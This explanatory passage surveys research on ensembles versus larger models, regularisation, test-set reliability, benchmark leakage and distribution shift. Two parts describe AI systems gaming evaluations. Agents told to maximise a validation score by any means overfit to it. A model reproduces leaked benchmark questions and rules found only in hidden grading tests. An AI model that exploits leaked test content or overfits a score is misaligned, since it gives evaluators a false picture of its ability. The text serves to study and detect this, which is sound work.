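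Splitting one large model into an ensemble can reduce accuracy only slightly. When Ruben and colleagues divided 1,024 features among more and more members on a two-class version of CIFAR-10, the error rose appreciably only once each member had no more features than there were training examples. Ensembles also stayed near their best error over a wider range of penalties than the single model did, which helps anyone who cannot tune the penalty carefully.

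Dern and colleagues tested whether ordinary neural networks follow the same pattern. They trained ensembles of three-layer networks, 256 units wide, on 12,000 examples of California house prices, and compared them with single larger networks that had the same total number of parameters. The test errors were nearly identical at every parameter count. These networks learn their own features, so the result goes beyond what the theorem covers, but it comes from one small regression problem.

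### Language models that reread their text

Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, found a clear advantage for ensembles. They trained transformers for multiple epochs on 10 to 100 million tokens of web text. For an 85-million-parameter model, validation loss was lowest after about 9 to 14 epochs, depending on the amount of text, and then rose while training loss kept falling. On 100 million tokens, the best number of epochs fell from 21 for the smallest model to 6 for the largest.

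They then compared four 85-million-parameter models with one model of twice the width. Doubling the width quadruples the number of weights, so both options had 340 million parameters, and both had a budget of 40 epochs. The ensemble's best validation loss was 0.16 nats per token lower than the wider model's. When they repeated the comparison from six starting sizes, the four-member ensembles had losses 0.12 to 0.20 nats lower than single models that were wider or deeper.

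Their explanation starts from the variance formula for an average, with the squared bias included. For squared error, call the expected square of one member's error "single", and the expected product of two members' errors "shared". Then

ensemble loss = shared + (single − shared)/M.

The error that all members share includes the bias and any error they pick up from the same training text, so adding members does not reduce it. The rest of each member's error comes from its own random start, and averaging M members divides that part by M.

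The two parts change differently over training. Yang and colleagues analyse random-feature models with exactly as many features as examples and no label noise. Late in training, the shared part settles near a floor while the member-specific part keeps growing, in proportion to the square root of the training time t. In one case they solve, the ensemble's loss for large M is approximately

floor + a/t + b√t/M,

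where a and b are constants. Setting the slope to zero gives t^(3/2) = 2aM/b, so quadrupling the number of members makes the best training time about 2.5 times as long. A model used alone has to stop when its own scatter begins to grow faster than the shared error falls. Averaging suppresses the scatter, so the members can go on reducing the shared error for longer. In other cases the best time grows in proportion to M, or levels off, depending on how the signal is spread over the features.

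The language models behaved similarly. With 20 members trained on 20 million tokens, the part of the loss that averaging removes shrank roughly as 1/M. At a given ensemble size, that part was nearly constant for the first 1,000 training steps, about six and a half epochs, and had grown about tenfold by epoch 40. The best number of training epochs grew only as M^0.27, so it was about 45% higher for four members than for one. The theory assumes fixed features and squared error, so Yang and colleagues claim only a qualitative match.

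### Different networks find different features

The theorem for random features assumes that training cannot change the features. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) argue in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* that ensembles of neural networks help because training does change the features, but stops before each network has learned all the useful ones. They call this the multi-view account because many images can be recognised in several ways. For example, wheels, headlights or windows alone are usually enough to recognise a car.

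Suppose there are two classes, each with two identifying features, such as wheels and headlights for cars. In each class, 80% of images show both features, 10% show only the first and 10% show only the second. Early in training, a network learns one feature per class, say wheels, which is enough to classify 90% of the training images correctly. Those images then contribute almost nothing to the gradient. The remaining 10% are too few for the network to learn headlights, so it memorises them using their random noise. Its training error is zero and its test error is 10%.

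Which feature a network learns depends on its random starting weights. With five networks, the chance that all five learn the same feature for cars is 2/32, or about 6%. Otherwise, at least one network recognises the cars that the others miss. In the example, features of the wrong class appear in an image at only a tenth of full strength, so the average is correct even if only one network in five recognises the car. The expected test error falls from 10% to about 0.6%.

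Allen-Zhu and Li prove a version of this for two-layer convolutional networks on data with such a structure. The ensemble's error is at most about a fiftieth of a single network's. A student network of ordinary size does equally well when trained to match the ensemble's probabilities, because they carry information that the labels lack. If a car's headlights look a little like a cat's eyes, the ensemble gives "cat" a small probability, and the student has to learn about the eyes to reproduce it.

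Their main experiment compares averaging ten separately trained networks with training the sum of the ten as one large model. The table gives test accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. In the second row, each model is linear in features that a network's random starting weights determine.

| Features | One model | Average of ten | Sum of ten, trained together | Student of the average |
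|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned (ResNet-34) | 71.7 | 76.9 | 68.9 | 73.7 |
| Fixed (from a small ResNet) | 31.9 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 31.4 |

With fixed features, training the models jointly beat averaging them, as the theorems of Dern and Ruben would suggest, and the student gained nothing from the ensemble. With learned features, the large joint model did worse than a single small one. Here the student kept about two fifths of the ensemble's gain, so an ordinary ResNet-34 can represent some of what the ensemble has learned, but it does not learn this from the labels alone.

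Widening a single network works better than training ten branches together, though. In the same experiments, one network five times as wide as a ResNet-28-2 reached 81.5% accuracy, against 81.1% for the average of ten ResNet-28-2 networks. The wide network has about 25 times as many weights as one narrow network, or two and a half times as many as all ten together. A larger network can therefore match an ensemble on these images, but it needs more weights.

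The multi-view account also depends on the data. When Allen-Zhu and Li trained networks on artificial inputs drawn from normal distributions, averaging barely changed accuracy, even with 10% of the labels wrong. Kim and colleagues cite the account to explain their ensembles of language models, but nobody has identified the separate "views" in their text data.

### What accounts for the disagreement

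The difference between fixed and learned features explains much of the conflict, but not all of it. Dern's house-price networks learned their features and still gained nothing from averaging. This may be because a few numbers describing each house contain fewer alternative features to learn than photographs or text do.

The comparison also depends on how close the models are to the size at which they can just fit their training data exactly. Dern's networks had several times more weights than training examples, and in that range the theory predicts that an ensemble and one larger model perform equally well. Yang's language models were much closer to the threshold. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, a model with 85 million parameters can store about 0.3 billion bits, while 100 million tokens at a loss of four nats per token contain nearly 0.6 billion. Near the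 threshold, a model's predictions depend heavily on its random start unless something constrains the model.

In random-feature models, whether an ensemble does better than one larger model depends on regularisation. Yang and colleagues simulated models with half as many features as examples and found that, at large budgets, adding members worked better than widening one model to have as many features as examples. Without a penalty, this widening takes the model to the peak of double descent, but by Ruben's theorem the wider model does better when the penalty is optimal.

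Yang and colleagues used no weight decay in any of their matched comparisons, which weakens the 0.16-nat result. Kim's group found that large models trained on repeated text need up to 32 times the usual weight decay, so Yang's wide model was probably overfitting badly. Kim's comparison used tuned weight decay and still favoured the ensemble, which suggests that the lack of regularisation explains only part of the ensemble's advantage.

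The result also depends on how each study counts its budget. Dern and colleagues describe Abe's single network as four times as wide as a ResNet-18. It would then have about 16 times as many weights as one member and four times as many as the whole ensemble, so Abe's tie favours the ensemble if the budget is parameters. Yang and colleagues count 40 epochs for every run, even though the best model appears earlier. If each run stopped at its best epoch, their fitted exponents imply that the ensemble's members would train for about 1.45 times as many epochs as one small model alone, and the wide model for about 0.65 times as many. The ensemble would then use roughly 2.2 times as much training computation as the wide model.

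Most of these language models are small. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured how the effect of averaging changes with model size, using 72 comparisons of publicly released models. They define the spread as the members' average loss minus the ensemble's loss. In the DataDecide family of models, trained on C4 web text, the spread fell with the number of parameters N as N^−0.16, while a single model's loss above the irreducible floor fell as N^−0.25.

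Doubling a model's size therefore removes about 16% of its reducible loss, whatever the size. Averaging two models beats training one model of twice the size if it removes more than 16%. The share that averaging removes grows by about 23% for every tenfold increase in size, so the pair does better relative to the single model as size increases, provided both trends continue. The calculation depends on an estimate of the irreducible loss, which nobody can measure directly.

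Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also found that ensemble members disagree less when they share more of their training before separating. Building an ensemble by continuing one half-trained model in several ways saves compute, but it therefore loses part of the benefit of averaging.

### Whether to regularise members less

If averaging removes part of the variance, a penalty has less left to reduce. In the fifty-feature example with a signal of mean square 1, the best λ is half of d², the spread of the data in each direction. If averaging halved the variance, the best λ would also halve, to a quarter of d². In this example, the best λ is proportional to the variance that remains.

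People usually tune one model and use the same settings for every member of an ensemble. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) tested how much this worsens the ensemble's performance. Fredsgaard and Schmidt chose the weight decay once by the average validation loss of individual networks and once by the validation loss of the whole ensemble.

| Task | Members | Best decay, one model | Best decay, ensemble | Ensemble error, tuned singly | Ensemble error, tuned jointly |
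|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images (CIFAR-10) | 4 | 0.00075 | 0.00056 | 4.09% | 4.12% |
| Graphs (NCI1) | 4 | 0.0032 | 0.0027 | 19.22% | 18.47% |
| Tabular data (Covertype) | 8 | 0.000056 | 0.000018 | 3.31% | 3.16% |
| News articles (AG News) | 8 | 0.000056 | 0.000056 | 7.55% | 7.55% |

The ensemble worked best with a weaker penalty in three of the four tasks, but the gains were small. On the images, joint tuning gave a slightly lower loss and better-calibrated probabilities (predictions made with 80% confidence were right closer to 80% of the time), but it did not reduce the number of errors. It also requires training a whole ensemble for every penalty strength tested.

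Joint early stopping helped more and added almost no overhead, since the members can train in parallel. Fredsgaard and Schmidt stopped all members when the ensemble's validation loss stopped improving, instead of stopping each at its own best point. Training lasted longer, and the ensemble had a lower loss and fewer errors in all four tasks. The individual members generally ended with a higher loss than if each had stopped separately, as Yang's theory predicts.

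Scoring an ensemble this way requires validation examples that no member has trained on. If each member holds out a different part of the data, the members together train on all of it, and no such examples remain. That arrangement did worst in the early-stopping tests. Fredsgaard and Schmidt propose a compromise in which neighbouring members share half of their held-out examples, so that pairs can be scored together. This compromise did better than a common held-out set on the graph and tabular tasks when the held-out portion was large.

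Kim's group found the same pattern on repeated text, but the adjustment is limited. Mandal and colleagues built their best ensembles from heavily regularised models. When they fitted the members' weights jointly, some snapshots that were not among the best individually received substantial weight because they complemented the others.

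## What a small gap on a test set guarantees

Every comparison so far relies on error measured on a test set. A small gap between test error and training error shows that a model generalises, but only if the test error is close to the true error. The test error may differ from the true error if the test set is small, if people have used it many times to choose between models, or if its examples were in the training data. Even a perfect estimate of the true error applies only to new examples from the same source.

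### One model, one test

Suppose that developers finish a model and then test it once on n fresh examples. The model is a single rule fixed in advance, so Hoeffding's inequality applies directly. With probability at least 1 − d,

|test error − true error| ≤ √[ln(2/d) / 2n].

For 10,000 examples and d = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.0136, so the test error is within about 1.4 percentage points of the true error at 95% confidence. The formula doesn't depend on the model's size or how it was trained. A held-out test can therefore give a useful guarantee for a network with billions of parameters when bounds based on capacity cannot.

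The margin of 1.4 points allows for the worst case, a true error near 50%. If the true error is 10%, the test error will be within 0.6 points of it 95% of the time. Halving either margin takes four times as many test examples.

### Picking the best of many

The guarantee holds only for a model you chose before seeing its test score. As with the random spam filters earlier, the best score among many models is partly luck. If 1,000 models each have a true error of 10% and make their mistakes independently, the lowest error among them on 10,000 test examples will be about 9.0%.

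If all k models were finished before anyone ran the test, the earlier bound for a finite set of models applies to the test error too. With probability at least 1 − d, every model satisfies

|test error − true error| ≤ √[ln(2k/d) / 2n].

With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, this gives 2.0 percentage points for 100 models, 2.3 for 1,000 and 3.0 for a million. Going from 100 models to a million therefore adds only about one point, provided the comparisons are non-adaptive.

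However, researchers usually work adaptively, testing a model and using its score to design the next one. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, explains that models designed this way are not independent of the test data, which invalidates the guarantee.

In an extreme case of reusing a test set, someone submits 1,000 sets of random guesses for 10,000 yes/no test questions. About half the sets score slightly above 50% and the rest slightly below. The person reverses every answer in the low-scoring sets, which raises the average score to 50.4%, and then submits the majority vote of all 1,000. The vote scores about 60%, and would score about 79% with 10,000 sets, although its true accuracy is still 50%.

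With k = 1,001, the formula allows an error of only 2.3 points, but the vote is off by ten. This value is too small because k has to count every model the procedure could have produced, not just the models tested. The procedure used each of the 1,000 scores to decide whether to reverse a set, so it could have produced 2^1,000 different votes. With k = 2^1,000, the bound is 18.7 points.

*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes tuning on the test set as common practice.

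### What reuse did to ImageNet and Kaggle

By 2019 researchers had been tuning image networks on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images for almost ten years. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they collected photographs from the same website and a similar period, and paid online workers to pick out those that showed a given class.

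Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the new ImageNet images and by 3 to 15 points on the new CIFAR-10 images. The best ImageNet model went from 82.9% to 72.2%, a drop equal to about five years of progress.

Recht and colleagues split such a drop into three parts: chance, reuse of the old test set, and a difference between the two sources of images. With 10,000 new images, chance accounts for about one percentage point at most. The later models lost the least accuracy, whereas reuse should have made them lose the most, because their developers had tuned them against a test set already used in earlier work. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and each extra point of accuracy on the old images went with 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet images and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 images.

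The remaining explanation is that the images differ. For ImageNet, the researchers measured how often workers picked each image as an example of its class and built three test sets from the same pool of candidates.

| How the new images were chosen | Average share of workers who picked them | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original test set | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% of workers picked them | 85% | −3.2 points |
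| The most often picked | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three sets contain correctly labelled images, yet accuracy varies by about 14 points between them. Recht and colleagues conclude that the models fail on slightly harder images and that reuse of the test set is an unlikely cause. They acknowledge that reuse could still have inflated every model's score by the same amount. Ruling that out would take a second test set known to come from the same source as the first.

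Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, usually divides each test set at random into a public part, whose scores contestants see throughout the competition, and a private part that decides the winner. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared scores on the two parts in 120 competitions and found little sign of overfitting to the public part. The most popular competition scored by accuracy received 35,247 submissions, and its public and private scores stayed almost identical.

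The top tenth of submissions showed some overfitting, but its effect was typically less than one point of accuracy. Five of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy had larger differences, and all five had very small test sets or a split that was not random. One had about 4,000 test examples from only seven people, so the effective size of its test set was far smaller. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for a test set.

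Automated tuning shows a similar pattern on a smaller scale. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reanalysed large collections of tuning runs and found no overfitting to the validation data in about 60% of them.

### Why research agents did not overfit

These studies show that reuse did little harm, but not why. Roth (2026), in the Amazon Science article *Why don't machine learning research agents overfit?*, proposes that successful training recipes are short. A researcher may look at thousands of scores, but the resulting recipe is a brief list of familiar choices, such as a type of network, an optimiser and a batch size. A research community can't forget the last decade's results and repeat the work to test this idea, but AI agents can start from scratch.

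Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, ran the experiment with agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus. On each of eight datasets, which included tabular, image and text tasks among others, an "explorer" agent trained models and checked them against the same validation set for up to several hundred rounds. A "compressor" agent then read the record of the search and condensed the winning strategy into a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens. A fresh "reproducer" agent received that prompt and the training data, but no validation data and none of the explorer's code.

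The explorer's validation scores stayed close to its scores on a separate holdout set throughout. With 32-token prompts, the reproducers came within 5% of the explorer's performance, or beat it, at 38 of the 41 points where the explorer had set a new record. One language-model strategy survived compression to 16 tokens:

QKn 12L768 Mu .1 R² b2M 4x

Another agent reads this as a 12-layer network of width 768, an optimiser called Muon with a learning rate of 0.1, a batch of two million tokens and a few details of the layers. An eight-token version left out the batch size and two of the layer details, and the reproducers did clearly worse. With an empty prompt, they only matched the explorer's first attempt. The short prompts therefore contained information the explorer had learned from its search.

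A short prompt limits memorisation because it can store few of the validation labels. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, a 32-token prompt holds at most about 530 bits. The labels of 5,000 validation images in ten classes take about 16,600 bits, so the prompt could store at most about 3% of them. The background knowledge the reproducer uses to interpret the prompt does not count towards the prompt's length, provided none of it was learned from the validation data.

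The formal guarantee is the k-model bound again, with k as the number of possible prompts. For 32-token prompts and 5,000 validation examples, the bound is loose, allowing an error of about 20 points. It covers the reproducer's model, not the explorer's.

A second experiment gave a tighter guarantee for the explorer itself. After each attempt, the explorer was told only whether the new model beat the previous best. With 50 attempts and at most seven improvements, the seventh record can arise in about 14 million ways, compared with 2 to the power 50 possible sequences of yes/no answers when the number of improvements is not limited. For 5,000 examples, the simple bound is 4.7 points, and a sharper version gave intervals of 0.6 to 2.5 points on the five classification datasets. The agents did at least as well with these one-bit answers as with full scores.

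Bertran and colleagues also tried to make the theory fail by giving explorers the validation examples and telling them to maximise the validation score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the holdout score. Reproducers with 128-token prompts could not match any of these 38 results. They also failed at six of the other 64 checkpoints, so a failed reproduction is a good warning sign but not proof of overfitting.

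The weak point is the reproducer's background knowledge. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), the source of the idea, measures a strategy by how briefly one could explain it to an expert whose knowledge predates the benchmark. Claude was trained on years of papers about what works on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so it may already contain some of what researchers learned from those test sets. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that a model could also have memorised validation data during pretraining, and that datasets collected after its training would be a better test.

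### Test questions in the training data

If the test questions are in the training data, the test error is another training error. A model that has memorised the answers then has a measured gap close to zero, as the lookup table of emails would if someone tested it on its own entries.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for leaked test questions in four language models that had been pretrained but not fine-tuned. Each model saw a few solved examples and answered a question from a standard test, and the researchers then let it keep writing. Some models then produced other questions from the same test, in order, with the answers. One copied a misspelling from the original. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including the reference answer, and the input contained none of it.

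The table shows what share of HumanEval's 164 programming problems each model reproduced. It also shows each model's average score over 20 tests, before and after the researchers marked every leaked question wrong.

| Base model | HumanEval leaked | Average score | Leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
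| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

ERNIE-5.5-Flash, from the Chinese company Baidu, fell from first place to last. The corrected score can understate a model's ability, because the model might have solved some leaked questions without having seen them. It can also overstate ability when the exact-match rule misses leaks. HumanEval+ uses the HumanEval problems with stricter tests and its own reference solutions. By the exact-match rule, only 6.1% of it leaked into ERNIE, although the model could recite nearly all the original problems.

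Later training can also leak test content to a model. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model used for coding agents, was asked to list its instructions for 66 tasks. On 34 of them, it listed rules that appeared only in the hidden grading tests, while its predecessor did so on six.

A fresh version of a test is a useful check, but a lower score on it can have more than one cause. When researchers altered 89 familiar coding tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the drop may come from memorisation, and some may come from the altered tasks being harder, which is the problem Recht and colleagues had with their new images.

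### When the source changes

A model's error on data from a new source has a part that the generalisation gap leaves out:

error on the new source = training error + generalisation gap + change in true error between sources.

The bounds in earlier sections assume that all the data come from one distribution, so they limit only the generalisation gap. The best ImageNet model lost 10.7 points of accuracy on the new images, probably mostly because those images came from a different distribution. The evidence on whether the three remedies reduce this kind of loss is mostly indirect.

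**Limiting capacity** can help if the limit excludes features that behave differently in the new source. In the earlier example of a harmless exact fit, the model stored the training noise on 10,000 irrelevant features with a variance of 0.001 each, and its true error was about 1.1. If the variance of those features rises to 0.1 in the new source, predictions pick up all of the stored noise instead of 1%, and the error rises to about 2, no better than always predicting zero. A model limited to the ten useful features would stay at about 1.1, but it would do badly if the new source changed what those ten features mean.

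*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* found that language models fine-tuned with low-rank adapters kept more of their ability on tasks outside the fine-tuning data than fully fine-tuned models did. The adapters limit how far a model can move from one already trained on much broader text, so the benefit may not carry over to small models trained from scratch.

Penalties can help or hurt on a new data source. Suppose 100 training examples hardly vary in one direction, with d² = 1, and the noise has variance 1. Least squares then estimates the weight with a variance of 1, which adds only 0.01 to the error on the old source but adds 1 on a new source whose variance in that direction is 1. A ridge penalty with λ = 100 nearly removes this error if the true weight is zero. If the true weight is 2, it adds about 3.9 to the error on the new source, about four times as much as least squares does. On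 the old source, either method adds less than 0.04 to the error, so they are hard to tell apart using validation data from that source.

For image classifiers, data augmentation seems to improve accuracy on the old and new test images together. In Recht's CIFAR-10 comparison, the best network used heavy augmentation and lost only 2.9 points on the new images, while a model with fixed random features lost 12.5. The augmented network's small loss is about what its high accuracy on the old images would suggest, because new accuracy closely follows old accuracy once both are converted to a scale suited to probabilities. On that scale, a line through the random-feature model and an ordinary wide network predicts 95.1% for the augmented network on the new images, and it scored 95.5%. Recht and colleagues also tested a network trained to withstand tiny deliberate changes to its input, and it fell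 almost exactly on the same line as the others.

Averaging keeps one guarantee when the source of the data changes. The Krogh–Vedelsby identity holds for any inputs and labels, so the squared error of the averaged prediction is never greater than the average of the members' squared errors. Averaging does not remove mistakes that all the members share, which a change of source can easily cause.

Abe and colleagues used CIFAR-10.1, which Recht's group had built, as their second set of test images. The ensemble and the single wider network that were equally accurate on the original images were also equally accurate on these, so averaging gave no protection beyond the accuracy it had already gained on the original images.
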